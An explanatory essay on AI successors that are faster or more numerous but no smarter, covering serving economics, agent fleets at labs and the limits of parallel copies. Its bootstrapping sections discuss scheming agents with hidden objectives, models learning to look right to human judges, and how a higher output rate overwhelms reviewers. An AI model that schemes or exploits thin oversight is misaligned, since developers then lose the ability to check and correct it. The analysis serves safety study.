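# Serial speed and number of copies as parts of a capability jump between AI models

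## What changes when a new AI model is faster or more numerous but no smarter?

AI developers usually describe a new generation of language models by how much smarter it is, meaning that it solves harder problems than the last one or makes fewer mistakes on the same problems. But a new model can also run faster, or in more copies at once, without being any smarter. Suppose a developer replaces its current model with a successor that produces work of exactly the same quality, but runs ten times as fast or in a thousand times as many copies. The successor's individual answers would be no better, but it would get far more work done in a month.

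Whether a faster or more numerous model counts as a big advance matters for a leading proposal for keeping AI safe, in which each generation of models helps people check the next. The proposal assumes that the gap between successive generations is small. If a new model is no smarter than its predecessor but runs ten or a thousand times faster, or in that many times more copies, the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured by intelligence or by speed and number of copies.

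### Tokens, weights, copies and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are word fragments, usually a few letters long. It writes them one at a time, each depending on the text before it. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers (often many billions) that determine which token is likely to come next. The weights are stored as a large file that any sufficiently powerful computer can load and run, and each running instance is a copy of the model. All copies share the same weights, so they have the same skills and weaknesses, although two copies with different instructions will produce different text. An agent is a copy that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. It issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends.

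Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, list speed and copying as separate advantages of digital systems over brains. More computing power can speed up a system's sequential work, which they call depth, or let it do more work in parallel, which they call breadth. Copying is lossless. An operator can duplicate an agent's memory along with its program, and can start, halt and resume copies as demand changes. So an agent that has spent a day learning a company's software can become five hundred agents that know it equally well, which a firm can't do with an experienced engineer.

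### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Before today's language models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three kinds of minds far beyond the human. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes him, a speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". According to the 2018 paper, an AI whose hardware holds it to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

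*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It considers greater numbers less useful than greater speed. Many minds help only when someone can split the task into parts, the parts have to communicate, and no single part finishes sooner than it would have alone. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The exception is that a group can combine different people's knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single model would seem to gain less from this than people do, since they start from the same weights.

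Bostrom also claims that the three forms differ in "direct reach", because they are good at different kinds of task, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could in time build the others. So if a developer sets a new model that runs very fast or in very many copies to work on AI research, it could produce a smarter model sooner than the old one would have. Bostrom's claim can't be used to estimate how much sooner.

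Bostrom compared his three forms of superintelligence with human beings. This section compares one model with the next, and neither has to be superintelligent. A successor could be worse than a competent person at most of its work and still be ten times faster than the model it replaces. Keeping number, speed and quality separate takes some care, because definitions of very advanced AI tend to combine them. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, perhaps working ten times faster, and that may consist of millions of instances. A system could meet such a definition with many different mixtures of the three, which may call for quite different precautions.

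### Three quantities and their product

Per-copy quality is how good one copy's work is, regardless of its speed or the number of copies. Serial speed is how fast one copy works, in tokens per second or finished steps per hour. Copy count is how many copies run at once. An equal-quality successor is a new model that matches its predecessor's per-copy quality but has a higher serial speed, a higher copy count, or both.

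Quality and speed are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers two programs that give identical outputs for identical inputs, one faster than the other, and argues that the faster one is not necessarily more intelligent. But he also points out that many AI algorithms give better results with more computation, and he concludes that the boundary is hard to draw. Language models raise the same difficulty, because a model that writes out more reasoning before it answers often answers better, and a copy that runs ten times as fast can do ten times as much reasoning in the same minute. The sensible convention is to compare per-copy quality at an equal number of tokens per answer. If a faster copy then gives better answers because it had time to reason for longer, the improvement counts as an effect of speed.

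Hutter imagines a society of software minds that uses all its new computing power to add members, without making any of them more intelligent. The society may still invent more per year, and it might count as more intelligent as a whole, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doubts that this continues without limit, and he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. What a thousand copies achieve together therefore also has to be measured separately, because it can't be inferred from the quality of one copy.

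The simplest way to combine speed and number is to multiply them. The output rate is the work that all copies together produce in a day:

output rate = copy count × serial speed

In this example, a model runs as 100 copies, each finishing 6 steps an hour. A step is something a reviewer could look at by itself, such as one edit to a file. For both the model and its successor, one step in a hundred contains a fault. The last column gives how long a 600-step job takes when every step depends on the one before.

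| Model | Copies | Steps per hour, each copy | Steps per day, all copies | Faulty steps per day | Time for 600 dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 100 | 6 | 14,400 | 144 | 100 hours |
| Ten times faster | 100 | 60 | 144,000 | 1,440 | 10 hours |
| A thousand times as many copies | 100,000 | 6 | 14,400,000 | 144,000 | 100 hours |

The share of faulty steps stays the same, so their number grows in proportion to the output rate. As the last column shows, ten times as many copies would produce the same 144,000 steps a day as ten times the speed, but only the faster model would finish the long job earlier.

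The product is also an upper limit, because it assumes that no copy ever waits or has to coordinate with another. Hutter's analysis of speed explains part of the shortfall. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, their interaction doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations but gets fewer observations for each unit of thinking. An AI agent that generates tokens ten times as fast still has to wait for a slow website, a long software test or a colleague's reply, so it completes less than ten times as many steps per hour.

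### Why a small step is supposed to be a safe one

Bootstrapping means using a model that is aligned well enough (one that pursues the goals its developers intend) to help align and check its successor. *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an early statement of the idea: a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, that agent can oversee one smarter still, and so on up to the limits of the technology.

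*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes and criticises the current form of the plan. Developers begin with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Many instances of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2. The plan is structured like a proof by induction, with Agent 0 as the base case. The inductive step works only if each agent is capable of the research needed to align the next, so the hope, in the paper's words, is that "the capability gap remains small at each stage".

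Some critics would reject the plan at any step size. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that AI companies would be handing a problem of unknown difficulty to an untried technique, having in effect admitted that they cannot solve the problem themselves. For people who take the plan seriously, much depends on the step being "small", but they do not all mean the same thing by that. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* advises handing safety work over to AI systems only a little above the minimum "qualitative capability" that the work requires. That condition limits the quality of each copy but not the speed or number of copies. Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) considers a different kind of step, in which faithful simulations of one human expert first perform three-month tasks and then work together on a six-month task. Clymer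 concedes that the situation has changed between the two, but claims that the change is small and that its smallness is important. The simulations are no smarter than before, but the job is longer and more of them work on it jointly. A doubling is also much smaller than a thousandfold increase.

Bowkis and colleagues give each agent a single capability profile. They treat the number of instances as a resource for checking, because many copies of Agent N can help study Agent N+1. If the successor is of equal quality, the gap between the two profiles is zero, even though the increase in output rate may be the largest the developer has ever made.

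The Arbital argument is a reason not to dismiss the second reckoning. In that argument, the weaker overseer makes up for its lack of ability by thinking for a long time. A successor that produces more output per day leaves the overseer less time to think about each step. In the example above, ten people who read for eight hours a day would have 20 seconds for each of the predecessor's steps, 2 seconds for each step of the faster model, and 0.02 seconds for each step of the more numerous one.

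Copies of the old model can review some of the new model's work, but how many are available depends on why the developer can run more copies of the new model. If the developer has bought more computers, it can also run more copies of the old model, so the number of AI reviewers grows along with the work. If the new model just needs less computing power per copy, the developer can't run any more copies of the old model than before. The number of human reviewers stays the same in both cases.

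### Two answers

One argument that moving to a successor of equal quality is safe is that each output is as checkable as before. The usual worry about overseeing advanced AI concerns quality. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) locates the difficulty where a model's capabilities exceed those of its overseers, because people may then be unable to tell a good output from a bad one. An equal-quality successor does not cross that point unless its predecessor already had. Several of the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give for expecting hidden errors in AI research also concern quality. They expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones, to learn from human feedback how to look right to human judges, and perhaps to offer arguments that people cannot follow. All of these would be equally true of the old model, so replacing it adds no new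 kind of error. However, the old model's outputs may not have been very checkable. If reviewers used to miss a third of the faults, they will now miss at least a third of a much larger number.

The opposite answer is that the step is unsafe because nobody can check so many outputs. Bowkis and colleagues also make this point, though they argue it without an experiment on review under load. Agents that produce more research produce more errors in total, and human reviewers under pressure to work quickly become less likely to catch them. They add a problem that careful review of each paper would not fix. A safety assessment may draw on many results from copies with the same weights, and if those results share a mistaken assumption, people who treat them as independent evidence will be far too confident in the conclusion. An increase in number alone can therefore create a question of judgement,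 so the two answers are less opposed than they appear.

In Hutter's thought experiment, people outside an accelerating software society can for a while record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but their analysis falls further and further behind. If the minds inside are not much more intelligent than the people watching, the watchers can understand whatever they are still able to record, but by then the society has moved on. For a developer whose new model is no smarter than the last, how much harm this delay does depends on whether anything irreversible can happen before reviewers reach the relevant step.

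The two answers also lead to different predictions about more reviewing. If reviewers are limited by time, hiring more of them or running the successor more slowly should restore the share of faults they catch to its old level. If they are limited by judgement, they will still miss the kinds of faults that unhurried experts missed in the predecessor's work, however much time they have and however many experts the developer hires.

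## How fast do AI models run, and how many copies can a developer run at once?

Serial speed and the number of copies depend on the same chips, so a developer who wants more of one usually gives up some of the other. The size of this tradeoff depends on how chips produce text. A developer can change the balance between speed and copies at any time without training a new model.

### Why one copy can only write so fast

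A copy of a model writes its tokens one at a time, and for each one a chip has to run the text so far through the model's weights. Reading is faster because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together.

For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the read. Suppose a model's weights take up 200 gigabytes, and a server with eight chips can read 20,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. Reading all the weights once then takes 10 milliseconds, so a single copy can't write more than 100 tokens a second, however fast the chips calculate.

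While the server serves only one copy, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Operators therefore use batching: the server reads the weights once and applies them to the next token of many copies. Each copy also has stored notes on its own text, known as its cache, which the server must read as well. If each cache takes up 2 gigabytes, every additional copy adds a tenth of a millisecond:

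time per token = (size of weights + number of copies × size of one cache) ÷ memory speed

| Copies on the server | Time per token | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 12 ms | 83 | 1,667 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 30 ms | 33 | 6,667 |

Adding copies raises total output, but by less as the number of copies grows. Going from 1 copy to 20 slows each copy by about a sixth and multiplies total output by 17. Going from 100 to 200 slows each copy by a third and adds only a third to the total. At around 200 copies the server also runs out of memory, since the weights and caches together then fill 600 gigabytes, about as much as eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. An agent that has been working for hours on a large body of code has a bigger cache than one answering a short question, so fewer long-running agents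 fit on a server.

In the table, cutting the batch from 200 copies to 20 makes each copy 2.5 times as fast but reduces the server's total output to a quarter, so each token takes four times as much chip time.

Spreading one model over more chips can also raise speed, because each chip then has fewer weights to read. But the chips have to exchange partial results many times for every token, and the delay in each exchange doesn't shrink as the number of chips grows. Ege Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) combines the limits from arithmetic, memory speed and the links between chips in one mathematical model, and searches for the arrangement that gives the highest serial speed at each cost per token. In its results, more speed always costs more per token, and the cost rises steeply near the maximum speed.

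### Paying for speed

Some developers offer a faster, more expensive point on that curve. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at six times the standard price. Anthropic described it as the same model, configured to prioritize speed over cost. The price increase is of the same order of magnitude as the fourfold cost in the example above, but that example uses invented figures, and Anthropic may achieve its speed by other means.

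A fast mode is a very clear example of a change in speed alone. It uses the same weights, so each copy gives answers of the same quality, only sooner. If it had a new model name, it would count as an equal-quality successor under the definitions used here. A developer can also offer a faster product by using a smaller model, which has fewer weights to read but is usually worse at hard tasks.

Speculative decoding raises speed without touching quality, and makes use of the fact that models read faster than they write. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With the usual rule for accepting and rejecting, the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each drafted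 token with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the draft is *k* tokens long, one pass yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

tokens. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, that is about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one, less the time the small model spends on drafting. Easy text, such as boilerplate code, gains more than text where the next word is hard to guess. The method also works best when the batch is small, because it uses arithmetic capacity that a full batch would occupy anyway.

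Better chips can let a developer run models faster and run more copies at once. OpenAI has designed a chip for running models, called Jalapeño, and planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI's own tests on three public models found that the chip had 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak token output per watt of the commercial systems compared, and cut the delay in answering by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. Higher output per watt allows more copies where electricity is the scarce resource, while the delay is closer to a measure of serial speed. A developer may not get the best of both at the same setting.

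Better software can also increase the number of copies a developer can afford to run. According to the same article, OpenAI credits one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, with helping to improve the programs that serve its models to users, which cut serving costs by 20%. The same budget could then serve 25% more work, with no change in what each copy could do.

### From chips to copies

The number of copies a developer can run is the computing power available divided by the computing power each copy needs. With batching, the simplest calculation multiplies the number of servers by the number of copies on each. A developer with 1,000 of the servers in the example (8,000 chips) could run 20,000 copies at 83 tokens a second each, 100,000 at 50, or 200,000 at 33.

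Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer can run many copies of a new model almost as soon as training ends. Suppose the developer used those 1,000 servers to train the model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days, processing about 2.6 million tokens a second. Afterward, the same servers can generate 5 million tokens a second, enough to run the 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Training is slower, even though it uses the chips more efficiently, because the chips also have to calculate how to adjust each weight, which roughly triples the arithmetic per token.

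In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of instances of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He tied this forecast to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027, and added that slow software or the physical world might limit the instances. The forecast describes what the hardware could support. The developer decides how many copies work on AI research, and it also needs chips for customers, experiments and its next training run.

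Developers can quickly reassign chips to other work, though. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. The company attributes this to researchers finding other uses for the computing power.

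A developer can run thousands of agents on a model before its training ends, and can switch them all to newer weights in the middle of a job. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an internal model whose training began on 28 August. Within days, OpenAI had thousands of agents running on it while training continued. When a further trained version became available, OpenAI moved the running agents to it.

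### How many agents developers run

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for the agents working inside their companies, but they count different things. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. This figure counts copies running at once, but only those doing internal work on Anthropic's main platform. It excludes copies serving customers, so it is much lower than the number the company's chips could support.

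The figure also allows a rough estimate of how quickly the agents act. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reported that Anthropic screens each action before the agent carries it out, and that it made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month. If the decisions and the 30,000 agents refer to the same activity, each agent took about 45 actions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. An action may be as small as opening a file.

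Some of those 80 seconds may be idle time. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions sit idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 may include idle sessions. If so, and if the same share applies, only about 6,000 agents were writing or using tools at a given moment. Idle time also limits the benefit of faster generation. A fast mode that ran the active fifth of a session 2.5 times as fast would shorten the session by only 12%.

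OpenAI instead measures running time in agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of work by one agent. Before June 2026, its agents ran for less time in total than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In its November update, the figure had risen to 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues also give this figure per human workday, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day and reports that it was eleven times the level in May.

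The number of copies depends a little on whether the 5.7 agent workdays are used every calendar day or only on working days. At eight hours each, 5.7 agent workdays are 45.6 hours of running time. Agents can work through the night, so if OpenAI's researchers use that much every calendar day, each has on average 1.9 agents running around the clock. If they use it only on five working days a week, the average is about 1.4. Both averages are far below 5.7, mainly because an agent workday is only a third of a full day.

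But peak use was much higher than the average. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least 4 agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In OpenAI's earlier counts of this kind, the peaks included subagents, which are agents started by other agents. Without the number of researchers, we can't convert these figures into a company-wide total to compare with Anthropic's 30,000.

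Spending is even more uneven. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October came to $2,400 a day at public prices, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day, up 105%. In mid-August the figures were a little over $600 and $7,000. Median spending roughly quadrupled between August and October, while agent workdays per human workday almost doubled. The number of copies can't be inferred from spending alone, because a day's bill also depends on which model the agents use and how much they read and write per hour.

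### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-documented large fleet of AI agents so far worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe fluid motion. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens.

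These figures give an average serial speed:

130,000,000,000 tokens ÷ (10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second

Each agent would have written 13 million tokens in under four days. This is only a rough average, because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems during the run, and fewer than 10,000 may have worked on it at the start. If an average of 5,000 agents had worked on it, each would have written 82 tokens a second. Agents also spent some time running code and reading each other's messages, so their speed while writing was higher than the average.

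A speed of 41 tokens a second is ordinary. It lies between the two bottom rows of the table above, where servers are full and copies are fairly slow. The number of copies was unusual. Together they wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, which 82 of the example servers could deliver at 100 copies each. OpenAI's model is probably much larger than the one in the example and would need more hardware, but it could still have run without using a large part of the company's chips.

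The cost supports a similar conclusion, since running ten thousand agents for four days is a small expense for a leading AI company, though a large one for a university department. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. For comparison, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI safety experiment in which agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour, though that sum may include the cost of the experiments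 they ran.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra translate the agents' proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The translation and check took another 17 hours. The check is strong evidence that the steps follow from one another, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. But OpenAI ran the check itself, and when it announced the result, TechSpot reported that outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as resolved, but a magazine article can't replace peer review, so independent verification is not yet established.

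## What can faster or more numerous copies achieve that one copy cannot?

OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One copy working at their average speed would have needed about a hundred years, so in practice the group could do something that a single copy couldn't. But 10,000 copies are not always as useful as one copy running 10,000 times as fast, and on some tasks neither is much better than one ordinary copy.

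### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. Suppose each copy solves it with probability *p*, independently of the others. One copy fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* copies fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
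|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at a task looks incapable in a single test, but if ten thousand copies each try once, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3 ÷ *p* attempts, or 3,000 for this model. Greater speed has the same effect as more copies here, because one copy running a thousand times as fast can make a thousand attempts in the time a slow copy needs for one.

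The formula can greatly overestimate success when it uses an average over many problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the others. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second. But the model's average success rate is 10%, and someone using the table's figure for 10% would expect a hundred attempts to solve nearly everything.

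A correct answer among a thousand is also of little use unless someone can find it. The usual method is best-of-*n*, in which a checking program or another model scores all *n* answers and the operator keeps the best. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) cites *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) as an earlier study of the method. Its success depends heavily on the checker. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, a thousand attempts produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept about ten of them as well as the right one, and more attempts would not improve that ratio. The Lean check that OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof is much stricter, but few kinds of work have a comparable check.

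If no checker exists, the operator can take a majority vote among the copies. Voting works well when each copy is more likely to be right than wrong. On a yes-or-no question that each copy gets right 60% of the time, the vote is right 75% of the time with 11 independent copies and 98% of the time with 101. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, adding copies makes the vote less accurate, and it is right 25% of the time with 11 copies and 2% of the time with 101.

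When many answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. If 30 of 100 copies give the right answer, it beats 70 different mistakes but loses to a single mistake made by 35 copies. Copies of one model share their weights, so a misconception that misleads one is likely to mislead others. On hard problems, most of the benefit shown in the table is lost when the answer is chosen by vote. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred copies finds the right answer, but that answer will usually appear only once or twice, and any more common mistake will outvote it.

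### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

More attempts may not help if each one stops too early. Mirtaheri and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle. The model receives a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, a starting point, and two possible destinations. It has to name the only destination that can be reached from the start. A random guess is right half the time. To do better, the model has to follow the connections in sequence, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

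In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths of length *L*. The paper analyses a solver that can look up the neighbours of one point at each step. It always finds the answer with *L* − 1 steps, but with (*L* − 2)/2 steps or fewer it is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. For paths of length 100, these limits are 99 and 49 steps. If a thousand copies each stop after 49 steps, a vote among them is still right only half the time.

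This solver simplifies a language model, and Mirtaheri and colleagues concede that the simplification lacks direct theoretical backing. They also prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can solve every puzzle of this kind with one sufficiently long chain of reasoning. They prove too that a vote over many very short chains does hardly better than chance on large puzzles, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the puzzle's size. The proof relies on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

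The experiments used puzzles with a series of junctions, where the model can take a short route, a long route or a dead end. Small models were trained from scratch on different kinds of worked example. Some examples contained only the shortest path. Others were longer because they recorded a systematic search, including its wrong turns. On the hardest puzzles, the model trained on searches always found a valid path, and the model trained on shortest paths never did.

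The short-chain model performed about as well as guessing at each junction. At depth *d*, a measure of how many junctions the puzzle has, guessing succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (3 × 4^(*d*−1)). When the researchers drew many short chains at depth 3, where this probability is 1 in 48, the results followed the formula for repeated attempts. By that formula, about 140 short chains would give a 95% chance of finding a valid path. If the same pattern holds at depth 5, where the probability is 1 in 768, reaching 95% would take about 2,300 chains. Each further level of depth multiplies the number of short chains by four, while the search-trained model still needs only one chain, which gets somewhat longer.

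Mirtaheri and colleagues tested three open models, each with about 32 billion weights, on a puzzle that has to be solved in order. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did noticeably better than chance, and below that length voting among several chains of reasoning hardly helped. Once the chains were long enough, adding more of them took less compute to raise accuracy than lengthening them further. The results show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

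A slow copy can also write a long chain of thought if someone waits for it. Speed therefore adds an ability when the result has a deadline, such as when a company has to repair a security flaw before an attacker exploits it.

Longer reasoning, however, is not always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares different answers by the same model to the same question. On mathematics tests, the answer with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more likely to be right than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model. Across all the tests, the answer with the longest reasoning was 5.4 to 18.8 points less likely to be right. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning and then fell.

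These comparisons don't contradict the puzzle results. A chain may be long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong, and cutting it short would not then have produced the right answer. But the comparisons do show that a faster copy won't necessarily gain from using its extra speed to reason for longer. They also suggest that extra copies could be used to run the same question several times and take the answer that arrives first.

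### Teams of agents

The copies discussed so far worked on the same problem without communicating. Agents can also divide a task among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of such teams with single agents. Researchers from Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team of up to four agents, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The instructions, tools and total computing budget were the same throughout, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

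In independent teams the agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their outputs. In centralised teams a coordinating agent assigned the work and combined the results. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
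| Office tasks with many tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Repairing faults in software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a poor task to divide. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object in three turns. In one recorded run, a team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

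Decentralised teams, whose agents talked directly to one another, did slightly better than a single agent on web research and office tasks but completed only 33% of the Minecraft tasks. Hybrid teams, which combined a coordinator with some direct messages between agents, completed 35% of them. Overall, teams scored an average of 0.3% below single agents in relative terms, though that average combines very large gains and losses. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks are a partial exception, since decentralised teams completed 66% of them.

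The software result is weak evidence either way. Kim and colleagues used only 20 software problems per model, so the gap between 52% and 51% amounts to about two attempts out of 160. The error amplification they report, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

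A developer that switches to a successor it can run in more copies would usually have more total computing capacity for its agents, so it wouldn't have to give each one less. It could also assign one agent to the Minecraft task and use the others elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows more about how dividing a task badly hurts performance than about the limit of what extra copies can do. It also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

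Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, varying only the number of agents. The tokens used per agent fell until there were about 8 agents and then rose again. They treat 8 as the most efficient team size, but tokens per agent can't establish that, because an agent in a larger team may use fewer tokens simply by doing less of the work. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the scaling experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications or how long they took to build.

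The paper's title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software projects in which Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. Part of the problem is communication, because a team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. That makes 28 pairs for 8 agents, 496 for 32 agents, and about 50 million for the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents. A large group can work only if most pairs of members never need to talk to each other.

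Wu and colleagues also built a team of agents with specialised roles around a coordinator, and the other agents sent each other few direct messages. Using a coordinator reduces the number of messages, but the other agents have to wait for it. The team produced work of similar quality to existing systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

### Waiting and coordination in research

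Research combines work that divides easily with work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a change makes a fraction *f* of the job *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, an agent spends 20 days on reasoning in which each step depends on the last, 50 days on programming that any number of agents could share, and 30 days waiting for experiments.

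| Change | Reasoning | Programming | Experiments | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast | 2 | 5 | 30 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Ten times as many copies | 20 | 5 | 30 | 55 | 1.8 |
| A thousand times as fast | 0.02 | 0.05 | 30 | 30.1 | 3.3 |
| A thousand times as many copies | 20 | 0.05 | 30 | 50.1 | 2.0 |

Experiments limit how much time either more copies or faster copies can save, and a thousand copies finish a project later than a single copy running ten times as fast. But this comparison applies to one project of a fixed size. If the developer has enough chips for the experiments, the extra copies can work on hundreds of other projects at the same time, which completes many more projects without finishing any single one sooner.

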